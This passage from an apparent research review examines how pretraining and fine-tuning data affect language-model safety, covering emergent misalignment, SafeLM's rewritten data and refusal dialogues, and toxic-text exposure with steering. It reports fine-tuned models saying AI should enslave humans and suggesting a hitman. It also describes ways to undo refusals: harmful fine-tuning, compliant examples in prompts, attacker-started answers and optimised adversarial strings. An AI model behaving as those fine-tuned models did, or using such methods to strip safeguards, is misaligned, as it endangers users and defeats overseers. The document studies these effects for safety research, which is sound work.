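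The parcel email raised the question of whether a network stores a text's facts, voice and stance separately. A sarcasm feature that responds to mockery of any subject is evidence that the network stores some information about tone separately from topic. The separation is probably incomplete, because other features responded to only a few topics. Vetter and colleagues didn't have the models' training data, so they used a similar public collection. They could therefore show which pages activate a feature but not which pages created it.

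### Narrow training that changes general character

If a network stores traits in a form that many subjects share, training it to behave badly in one area might make it behave badly in others. This happened in an experiment that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for programming help followed by code with a security flaw that the reply didn't mention.

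The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of harmless questions, 20% of its answers were what the researchers call misaligned, compared with none before the training. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. Other researchers have produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

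Most of these models still refused openly harmful requests, while models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious. An attack success rate counts compliance, so it could miss that a model has become broadly malicious.

The effect also occurs without post-training. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers after training on the insecure code, and did so more often than the post-trained version. Because the base model responded to everything with code, the researchers had to put their questions inside a computer program.

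Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. Someone who adds security holes to a beginner's program without saying so is probably malicious or careless. On this reading, training on the code makes the model more likely to play the Assistant as that kind of person, including traits that the code itself doesn't show.

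At least two findings complicate the answer. First, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences written by another misaligned model, even after numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, are removed. A reader would not find a villainous character in such data. Second, the examples in a harmful dataset differ in how much they influence the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each example added to the misalignment, and could considerably strengthen or weaken the effect by filtering on that estimate.

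It is also unclear how much fine-tuning on bad answers reveals about pretraining on harmful web pages. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 or 1,000 of the pages that most activated their harmful features, after tidying up the pages and adding a matching request to each. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent in that run. When they instead fine-tuned models on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same pages as inspiration, misalignment reached 10.4% and fewer than 10% of answers were incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% misalignment under the same conditions, so the content of the pages also contributed.

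The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written wording made the difference. They suggest that a model learns the villain character in pretraining and that suitable fine-tuning makes the assistant take on that character. If so, a harmful page may have little effect on an assistant's character until later training data shows the assistant saying similar things. Cleaning the pretraining data might not prevent that later effect, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that such fine-tuning misaligned all four of its models, whatever their pretraining data.

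### The same words with a different stance

All this makes it plausible that a model picks up the stance of its training text as well as the facts. A direct test would hold the facts fixed and vary only the stance. The closest training experiment is a control by Betley and colleagues, who kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a security class. A model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent and that the content alone does not produce it.

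This is strong evidence that context changes what a model learns from identical words. But the two versions differed in what the user wanted, and neither contained text praising or condemning insecure code. The test also used fine-tuning on short exchanges, so the result may not apply to training on billions of words of web pages.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran a similar comparison using prompts instead of training. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, either as examples of an assistant's replies or as excerpts from documents, and then asked it unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% with the documents and was about 30 percentage points higher with the examples. When the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from zero to 68%. Safe advice with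 a similar instruction produced no misaligned answers. In this model, then, the effect needed both harmful content and a reason to treat it as behaviour to continue. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several others showed no such gap between examples and documents.

Liu and colleagues also kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the advice as bad examples, or as cases involving other people. Neither version produced the effect. Since the neutral label worked as well as the disapproving one, we can't tell from this result whether disapproval adds anything.

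No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical models on approving, neutral and condemning versions of the same facts. Such an experiment would need to keep document length and style the same, and test the models with both harmless and hostile openings. Rewriting harmful text usually changes both its voice and its stance, and often removes some of the facts, so any of these three changes could explain a drop in harmful output after rewriting.

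## Does rewriting harmful text make a model less harmful?

The main experiment on this question is by Maini and colleagues, who produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text and used it to pretrain SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They report that safety pretraining cut compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. Rewriting was only one of several changes they made, and it accounts for about a sixth of the fall, or somewhat more when compared with deleting the text.

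### Scoring the documents

The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 5 and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, use it to score a sample of pages from FineWeb. They handled pages differently depending on their scores.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept |
| 1 | Mild swearing, references to alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual financial or medical advice, passing mentions of politics or religion | Rewritten |
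| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activity | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for harmful acts, private personal data | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

The pages that Maini and colleagues rewrote were fairly mild, and many were not harmful text. A news report that briefly mentions a stabbing would probably score 3. The scale measures both how sensitive a subject is and how the text treats it, so it doesn't clearly separate harmful text from text about harm. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what happens when a developer rewrites hate speech.

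For the full collection of 600 billion tokens, the researchers used two cheaper classifiers and took the higher of their two scores. On held-out pages, this score was at least 1 for 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, but at least 3 for only 75% of the pages it had scored 3 or more. Some of the worst pages therefore probably went to the rewriting model as if they were mild. The classifiers also scored many harmless pages above 0, so a good deal of harmless text probably went to the rewriting model too.

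Even so, they did far better than older tools. A profanity checker that other developers had used on pretraining data flagged only 3% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored harmless text too high. It gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses that opened with a joke about the sun, citing "potential radiation exposure". The researchers rejected it for scoring but used it for rewriting because it was fast and fluent.

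### Instructions to the rewriting model

Maini and colleagues tried several versions of the rewriting instructions. An early one asked for a summary of the main points that avoided explicit details, but the model often left out important information. Another asked for a disclaimer at the start, but the results were sometimes wordy and still left out information.

Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students worked better. The researchers instructed the model to keep every idea, explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. They then wrote variants for other formats, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation between two friends, and a program chose one at random for each page. The variants printed in the paper all address children of about middle-school age.

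A sentence that quotes an insult is hard to make safe in isolation, so a rewriting model that follows the rule about single sentences will mostly paraphrase. As in the "vermin" example, paraphrasing makes the insult rarer, but it also gives the model trained on the rewritten text fewer examples of language it may later have to recognise.

The example about the Duluth lynchings shows how much a rewrite can change. The original page is little more than a photograph's caption and an empty comment form. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging while the third lies on the ground, and people in the United States bought such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewrite, the parent explains what lynchings were and connects them with racism. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print omits the place, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds that the victims were hanging from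 trees.

The original caption describes lynching neutrally, so it was already text about harm. The rewrite changed its stance from neutral to condemning and its voice from a caption writer's to a parent's. This example therefore doesn't show whether rewriting can neutralise racist propaganda.

### What happened to the worst pages

A language model instead turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant declines. The assistant politely explains the problem and, where it can, suggests an alternative. Llama 3.1 8B then turned these dialogues into articles of the kind found on educational websites. Maini and colleagues, who call these articles moral education, instructed the model to focus on the ethical principle and not on the particular request.

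Fraud was one of the categories for the dialogues. If the classifiers recognised the parcel email as a scam and scored it 4 or 5, the training data would contain a dialogue in which a user asks for such an email and an assistant refuses, and perhaps an article on why deceiving people is wrong. Neither would have to mention the small fee or the one-day deadline. A model could learn from them to refuse, but it would learn less about how the fraud works than it would from the consumer warning that a rewrite is supposed to produce.

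### How much of the fall comes from rewriting

Maini and colleagues ran an ablation, adding or removing one ingredient at a time, to find out which changes mattered. They pretrained models on different mixtures of text, then gave them similar post-training, which included practice in refusing harmful requests. After this, every model they tested complied with almost no harmful requests. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to make models refuse less often, and tested them again.

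| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral-education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags and guided decoding | 8.4% | −11.6 points |

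The last row combines the harmfulness tags with guided decoding, which uses them to discard risky continuations. Adding the tags also restores some of the original text, because they go into harmful passages.

How much rewriting helps depends on what a developer would otherwise do with the text. Compared with leaving the text alone, rewriting lowered the attack success rate by 5.2 points, from 38.8% to 33.6%, which is 17% of the total fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. Compared with deleting everything above a score of 0, rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points, or 29% of the fall from 43.8% to 8.4%. If the moral-education articles also count as rewriting, though they keep little of the original information, the improvement over unaltered text is 10.3 points, about a third of the total.

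Rewriting may not account for even the full 5.2 points. The model in the third row trained on rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3, but on no version of pages that scored 4 or 5. Deleting those pages could explain part of the difference from unaltered text. It could also have made the result worse, in which case rewriting helped by more than 5.2 points. Training a model on the unaltered text without those pages would have separated the two effects.

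Maini and colleagues added refusals to a mixture that already contained rewritten text and did not test refusals alone. If refusals alone would have brought the rate down to 25%, the rewriting was unnecessary for this purpose. The improvement from refusals is unsurprising, because the test measures whether a model refuses and the dialogues give it practice in refusing.

Maini and colleagues attribute the rise to 43.8% to the lack of unsafe text in training, but there are other possible explanations. The safest pages may differ from the rest in some other way that makes refusals fragile. If so, adding almost any varied text might have helped, which would change how to interpret the 10.2 points.

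### Other possible causes of the improvement

The rewriting changed more than how the text treated harm. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to be a polite and cautious assistant, generated the new text. Much of it consists of dialogues and lessons in which a patient adult explains things. A model trained on billions of words of such text may become more like Llama in general, including in its readiness to refuse. One could test this by training a model on harmless pages that Llama had turned into the same kinds of lessons and seeing whether the attack success rate falls as much. Maini and colleagues do not report such a test.

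Chance could also explain a small difference. If the test had 500 requests, for example, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 36% would be about 3 percentage points. A gap of 5.2 points could then plausibly be luck, but a gap of 10.2 points would be hard to explain by chance. Two pretraining runs on the same mixture might also give different results, and the researchers report only one figure for each mixture.

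It seems unlikely that the attack success rate fell because the model became less capable. The average score on nine general tests was 42.8% with unaltered text and 43.5% with rewritten text. Excessive caution did not make SafeLM useless either, since it was at least as helpful as the ordinary model on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

These tests are less informative about whether rewriting preserved knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, the models scored between 27% and 29%, while guessing would give 25%. On a common-sense test with five choices, they scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Models that score this close to chance have little measurable knowledge to lose. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the score fell from 35.2% with unaltered text to 33.0% with rewritten text. This small drop may be noise, but one would expect a drop if rewrites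 leave out names and dates.

### Toxicity and compliance

The attack success rates above all measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, whereas toxicity usually refers to offensive text that a model writes when nobody has asked for it, such as an insult in reply to a customer's question about a late parcel.

The two overlap, because some of the harmful requests ask for toxic text. Maini and colleagues give examples from SmolLM-1.7B-Instruct, an existing model of the same size, which answered such requests and in one case planned a campaign to ridicule overweight people. But a model could refuse to plan that campaign and still be rude in other conversations.

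The safety-pretraining study's closest measure of toxicity is a test of how base models continue unfinished harmful passages. The ordinary base model continued them harmfully 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%. This is good evidence that pretraining data affects what a model writes before any post-training. However, the lower rate reflects all the data changes together, so we can't tell how much rewriting contributed. The test also used only harmful openings, so it doesn't show what the models write after harmless ones.

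The researchers also drew up lists of phrases connected with different kinds of harm and searched the training text for them. The phrases were much rarer in the rewritten pages than in the originals. Some of them, such as "suicide hotline" and "defamation lawsuit", are more typical of text about harm than of harmful text, so the count partly measures how often a page mentions sensitive subjects.

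Even so, rewriting probably reduces toxicity at least somewhat, because it removes hostile text from the training data, as deletion does. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both found that models trained on less toxic text were less toxic when continuing harmless prompts. Maini and colleagues did not run that test on a model trained with rewritten text, so for now the conclusion is based on rewriting's similarity to deletion.

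### Tests by other researchers

*Deep Ignorance* includes an independent test of two post-trained models from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion parameters. One was the ordinary baseline. The other was trained on data "filtered for toxic and harmful text", which may or may not mean the version with rewritten pages. The researchers attacked both models in several ways and graded their answers to 250 harmful requests. The graders considered whether the model tried to help and how correct and specific its answer was.

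After further training on thousands of harmful examples, variants of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant than variants of the baseline. When the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered models were on average substantially more vulnerable than the baseline. Both models resisted two other kinds of attack fairly well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text, was effective, so models of this size can be made more robust.

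The filtered model's weakness to examples in the prompt partly fits the earlier calculation, in which changes to the training data helped least after hostile openings. That could explain why the filtered model was no better than the baseline, but not why it was worse. Perhaps it had seen too little harmful text to recognise the pattern, which would match Maini and colleagues' explanation of their 43.8% figure. With two small models, the difference could also be due to chance variation in training.

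Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, compared SafeLM with a baseline they had trained themselves. Both models complied with almost no direct harmful requests at first, but with more than 75% after further training on harmful examples. With guided decoding, SafeLM still complied with more than 60%. The two models had different pretraining and post-training data, so the comparison can't show the effect of rewriting alone. But the results support the conclusion in *Deep Ignorance* that safety pretraining gives little protection against someone who deliberately trains a model to comply.

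This does not contradict the original result, because Maini and colleagues used harmless math problems. A company that adapts a model may accidentally weaken its refusals, and SafeLM seems much better protected against that than an ordinary model. But a person who wants harmful answers can choose training data that teaches the model to give them.

### An invented world where rewriting did worse than deletion

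Li and colleagues also tested rewriting directly, using invented medical facts so they could control everything a model saw. The invented drugs have safe or dangerous effects. A sentence can name the drug first, as in "drug B leads to heart failure", or the effect first, as in "heart failure can be caused by drug B". The researchers counted only the second sentence as harmful, because it answers the question of how to cause heart failure. The first could be a warning about side effects.

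They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on several versions of this text, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then tried to undo the refusals. The table shows the attack success rate when an attacker writes the first words of the answer, and again after further training on harmless data.

| Treatment of the harmful sentences | Attacker starts the answer | After harmless further training |
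|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to call the effect dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Deletion did not work well, because a model that has learned drug B leads to heart failure can often infer what causes heart failure. When the researchers also deleted all the other sentences about dangerous effects, the attacks almost always failed, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

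In the invented world, rewriting did even worse than simple deletion, but for SafeLM it did better. After harmless further training, the SafeLM model trained with rewritten text complied with 33.6% of requests, compared with 43.8% for the model trained only on the safest pages. The setups may help explain the different results, since the invented world differs from the web in many ways and a fixed template that calls something dangerous is much cruder than a lesson written for a particular text. The kind of harm also differs. In the invented world, a harmful answer states which drug has which effect, so a rewrite that condemns the effect but still names the drug gives the model another chance to learn that fact. Many of the requests in the SafeLM tests, such as the one for a campaign of ridicule, need no special knowledge, so the model's willingness to comply matters more.

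### When in pretraining to start

Maini and colleagues applied their measures from the beginning of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, tested whether that was the best time. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Each model trained only on safe text until the measures began, and another model trained only on safe text throughout.

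The best starting point depended on how the model generated text.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | At the beginning |
| After post-training | After 20% or 60% | At the beginning |
| After further training on mathematics | After 20% | At the beginning |

With ordinary sampling, the base model that trained on safe text throughout was the least safe, which agrees with the earlier finding that the safest pages alone are not enough. An early start makes sense for guided decoding, which relies on the harmfulness tags, because it gives the model longer to learn what they mean. Sam and colleagues' conclusion that earlier is generally better fits the results with guided decoding, but with ordinary sampling it helped to begin with a period of safe text.

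The pattern was different for attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference. With guided decoding, models that started after 20% or 60% were much more robust than those that started at the beginning or never. So no single starting point was best in every test.

Models that started earlier also trained on more rewritten text and refusals, because Sam and colleagues did not hold that amount constant. The difference in amount can't explain why starting after 20% of training worked better than starting at the beginning, since the better model had seen less of this text. It could explain some of the advantage over starting later.

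The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the activity of each model's final layer for 500 safe and 500 unsafe pages, then tested it on other pages. The classifier was better at telling safe pages from unsafe ones when the measures had started earlier, especially when the data included harmfulness tags. Starting early seems to help a model represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, although with ordinary sampling, the model with the clearest separation did not behave best.

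As in the earlier work, rewriting was not tested on its own. Sam and colleagues ran one series of models without the tags, but those models still trained on refusals as well as rewritten pages. Each pretraining run took about a week on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, so it is expensive to vary one ingredient at a time or repeat a run to see whether a result was due to chance. Manifund's *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal for experiments on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, budgets $742,500 for computing time, with two pretraining runs for each size. Those experiments would compare training methods and starting points, but none would test rewriting.

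## Does a model need raw harmful text in order to avoid producing it?

The SafeLM model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on unaltered text. Maini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. If they are right, developers who clean their data may make their models harder to control. And if models must see the original text to get that exposure, rewriting it has the same drawback as deleting it.

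Post-training may leave a model able to write toxic text, so a developer who wants to suppress insults has to detect and oppose toxicity inside the network. A network trained on very little toxic text may represent toxicity poorly, mixed with unrelated concepts. Attempts to suppress toxicity would then miss some of it and damage other abilities.

### Filtering and the ability to recognise toxicity

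Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering affects both a model's toxic output and its ability to recognise toxic text. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents based on Perspective scores, which run from 0 to 1. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive text and hate speech. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

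| Documents removed | Data kept | Recognition of toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Stricter filtering made the output less toxic but also worsened recognition. The middle setting achieved two thirds of the strictest filter's reduction in toxic output, with about a third of its loss in recognition. Most of the strictest filter's loss came from two sets of adversarial examples, on which scores fell by about seven and nine points. Scores on the other two tests fell by less than two points.

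The strictest filter also removed 39% of the data, which alone could have hurt recognition. But the lost data is probably not the main reason recognition got worse, because a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4 and still improved recognition. The quality filter also made the output more toxic. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining, since later methods can curb toxic output.

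### Probes and entanglement

Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, to find out how well the network represents toxicity. For each text, they record the activity h, a list of numbers, and a human label. Training finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for most toxic texts and negative for most others. If the probe also classifies new texts accurately, the network represents toxicity in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum. Scaling w to length 1 gives a direction for toxicity, like those other researchers have found for sarcasm and "evil".

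A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i,

where each direction v has length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that shares a line with another has an entanglement of 1.

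Suppose a network represents toxicity, medicine and cooking in only two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, at 0°, 60° and 120°, every pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5, so each feature's entanglement is 0.5. Moving the activity two units away from toxicity then changes the readings for medicine and cooking by one unit each. If toxicity is instead at 90°, medicine at 10° and cooking at 170°, toxicity's entanglement falls to cos 80°, or 0.17, and the same move changes the other readings by only 0.35 each. But medicine and cooking now lie almost on one line, with an entanglement of 0.94, so the network can hardly change one without changing the other.

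Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether scarce data makes a feature more entangled. They trained tiny networks with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources and varied how much data came from one of them. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As they added data, entanglement fell sharply towards about 0.8, the average for the other features. The sequences contained nothing toxic, so the result concerns scarcity in general. It suggests that a network needs enough examples of a feature, but it doesn't show what kind of text they have to come from.

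### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

In the main experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture.

The models became better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts rose. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the network's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan posts than with none, and more of them were highly accurate. The researchers did not measure entanglement in these models, so the claim that 4chan posts disentangled toxicity is based on the probe results and the analogy with the tiny networks.

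The researchers then steered each model as it generated text, shifting the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity at one of three strengths. They used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering damaged the model's language.

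| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
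| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With strong steering, its ToxiGen score fell to 2.63, compared with 19.82 for the clean model. Even a prompt asking for respectful language worked slightly better on the 10% model, which scored 29.07, compared with 32.12 for the clean model.

The comparison under strong steering unfairly favours the 10% model. Its loss rose to 3.23 (a perplexity of about 25), while the clean model's rose only to 2.88 (about 18), and a model that writes less coherently may also write fewer recognisable insults. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With medium steering, the 10% model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 8.19 on ToxiGen, still far better than the strongly steered clean model. But that advantage disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 10% model scored 14.28 and the clean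 model 13.33. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, and if the steering used the same probes, it may have worked best on that kind of toxicity. The best evidence for the method comes from weak steering, where the 10% model was ahead on both tests with almost no extra loss.

The losses do not fit the theory very well. If the 4chan posts had disentangled toxicity from everything else, steering should have damaged the 10% model's other abilities less than the clean model's. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and by 0.28 in the clean one. The same setting may have steered the 10% model more strongly, which could explain both the greater damage and the greater fall in toxicity.

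Toxicity under steering rose again once the proportion of toxic text passed 10%, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment.

They also tried ordinary post-training, and the benefit depended heavily on the method. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good responses, the clean model scored 39.27 on ToxiGen and the 10% model scored 37.62. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs of responses, the scores were 38.86 and 27.45, and the two models had almost equal losses. The DPO result matters more in practice than the steering result because developers commonly train on ranked responses.

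A test with adversarial requests gave weaker evidence. Under strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 10% model. That gap could be due to chance, and the 10% model's language had also degraded more.

### How clean the clean text was

Li, Chen and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxic text. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of its documents have a Perspective score of at least 0.5. If those documents are average in length, 20 billion tokens of C4 contain about 120 million tokens of toxic text. The experiment therefore compares models trained on a little toxic text with models trained on a lot, and cannot show how a model trained on none would behave.

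This also makes it hard to apply the result to larger models. The 10% model was trained on about two billion tokens of 4chan posts. If 0.6% of a ten-trillion-token pretraining set is toxic, that is 60 billion toxic tokens. If the absolute amount matters, large models are already trained on far more toxic text than the 10% model was, even after ordinary filtering, and there is no reason to add any. If the proportion matters, they may still get too little. A larger network also has more dimensions, so its features may share directions less even without added toxic text.

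The evidence from larger models is thin. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on models with up to 70 billion parameters, says the company chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data. Its developers observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples in post-training to become reasonably safe. That agrees with Li, Chen and colleagues, but it was an observation made during development, not a controlled comparison. The developers also suspected that the light filtering was why their base models did no better than others on toxicity measures.

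### Whether the text has to be raw

The 4chan experiment compared adding hostile posts to the training data with adding nothing. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test the same number of tokens of journalism about hate speech, rewritten 4chan posts, or friendly conversation from another forum. The benefit could therefore have come from the hostile voice, the subject matter, or simply more slang and informal argument. Training models on these alternatives and steering them in the same way would show which of the three mattered.

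SafeLM provides some evidence that rewritten text is enough. Training a model on rewritten pages as well as the safest ones brought the attack success rate below that of a model trained on unaltered text. If the model trained on only the safest pages did badly because its training data didn't cover sensitive subjects, the rewritten pages added that coverage without the original wording.

Lack of exposure may not have been the problem. The safest pages exclude even mild swearing and casual medical advice, so a model trained on them misses much ordinary language as well as harmful text. In the later experiments by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that received rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start, so the two evidently differed in general knowledge too. SafeLM's attack success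 rate also measures compliance, while Li, Chen and colleagues measured how toxic a continuation was, and a model could need exposure to harmful text to control one but not the other.

Sam and colleagues' probe results suggest that rewritten text conveys the concept of harm less clearly than original text marked as harmful. Starting early improved the separation of safe and unsafe pages only slightly unless the data included harmfulness tags. But the tagged data adds labels as well as raw text, so the labels may explain the larger improvement.

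Another experiment suggests that a model can learn much about safety from labels on ordinary text. Li, Tang and colleagues, who built the invented medical world, also split ordinary educational web pages into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage they inserted a small classifier's verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this text classified safety better than models with safety post-training alone, although the researchers had added no hostile text.

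In the invented world, combining the verdicts with deletion of the sentences that answer questions about how to cause harm gave an attack success rate of 7.6% when an attacker started the answer and 2.2% after harmless further training. Deletion alone gave 30.6% and 43.2%. Accuracy on harmless questions was 75% with the combined method. The model learned to stop itself from producing the forbidden kind of sentence without ever training on one. But it had trained on plain statements that a given drug has a dangerous effect, and its post-training used the same verdicts. It therefore needed information about harm, but not examples of the harmful answers.

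For some subjects, a model may not need the raw text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that models trained without medical text could still recognise medical questions and learn to refuse them. They suspect that toxicity is harder, because its words are familiar from other contexts and only their use is toxic.

*Alignment Pretraining* cites the 4chan result in support of its own finding that adding documents in which AIs behave well improved a model's alignment more than just removing discussion of AIs that behave badly. But the added documents showed good behaviour in difficult situations, so the finding supports exposing a model to the subject, which rewriting also does, and not to raw examples of the behaviour a developer wants to prevent.

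### Recognition without control

A clear representation of toxicity would not guarantee that a model avoids toxic text. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on models that write code, cites evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful while producing the harmful response. Sam and colleagues' results fit this, since their model with the clearest separation was not the safest under ordinary sampling. Developers would still need a method that uses the representation to prevent toxic output.

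The opposite approach, having a model learn less from toxic text, can also make it much less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. The method reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models and by up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. The tests did not include a model trained on extra toxic text before DPO, so they don't refute Li, Chen and colleagues.

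### Releasing the model without steering

The case for adding toxic text depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every response. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the steering or the polite prompt, and the 10% model is then worse than the clean model. Without steering, it scored 49.50 on ToxiGen and 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model scored 41.40 and 31.15. Adversarial attacks succeeded on about four fifths of requests with either model, so the extra toxic text gave no protection by itself.

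Post-training changes the weights, so the benefit under DPO would remain after the weights are published, at least until someone trained the model further. Li, Chen and colleagues cite work showing that a simple shift inside the network can override the effect of DPO. A developer who adds raw toxic text and publishes the weights therefore accepts a more toxic base model in return for a safeguard that a user can remove.

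## Can a model train on harmful text without taking on its voice?

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. Several groups have looked for ways to keep harmful text in the training data without making the model more toxic. They leave the original words unchanged and either add something, such as a label or a comment, or change which words count towards the loss.

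It matters where the label goes. If x is a passage and c is its label, we can split the probability of the two together in two ways:

p(c, x) = p(c) · p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x).

When the label comes before the passage, a model learns one distribution for text labelled good and another for text labelled bad, and whoever runs the model can then choose the good one. When the label comes after the passage, the model learns to write the passage as an ordinary model would, and then to label it good or bad. It can detect that it has written something harmful and stop, but it is no less likely to write harmful text in the first place.

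### Labels before the text

Putting a label before the text it describes is called conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran a toxicity classifier over every sentence of 1.95 million documents and placed a special token meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on the labeled text. To generate text, they started with the "good" token.

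On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the classifier gave the ordinary model's text an average score of 0.0141 and the conditionally trained model's text 0.0011. Conditional training also worked better than deletion on this task and didn't make the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage. It worked best when the labels were used from the start of training. In a second task, avoiding personal data such as email addresses, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

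The tenfold fall in toxicity is probably overstated, because the same classifier labeled the training data and scored the output. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 training sentences are toxic and the classifier catches 40. It labels the other ten good, so about 1% of "good" sentences are toxic, and a model that matches its data will write a toxic sentence about 1% of the time when asked for good text. The true rate has fallen from 5% to 1%, but the measured rate would fall to zero if the classifier missed the same kinds of toxic sentences in the output.

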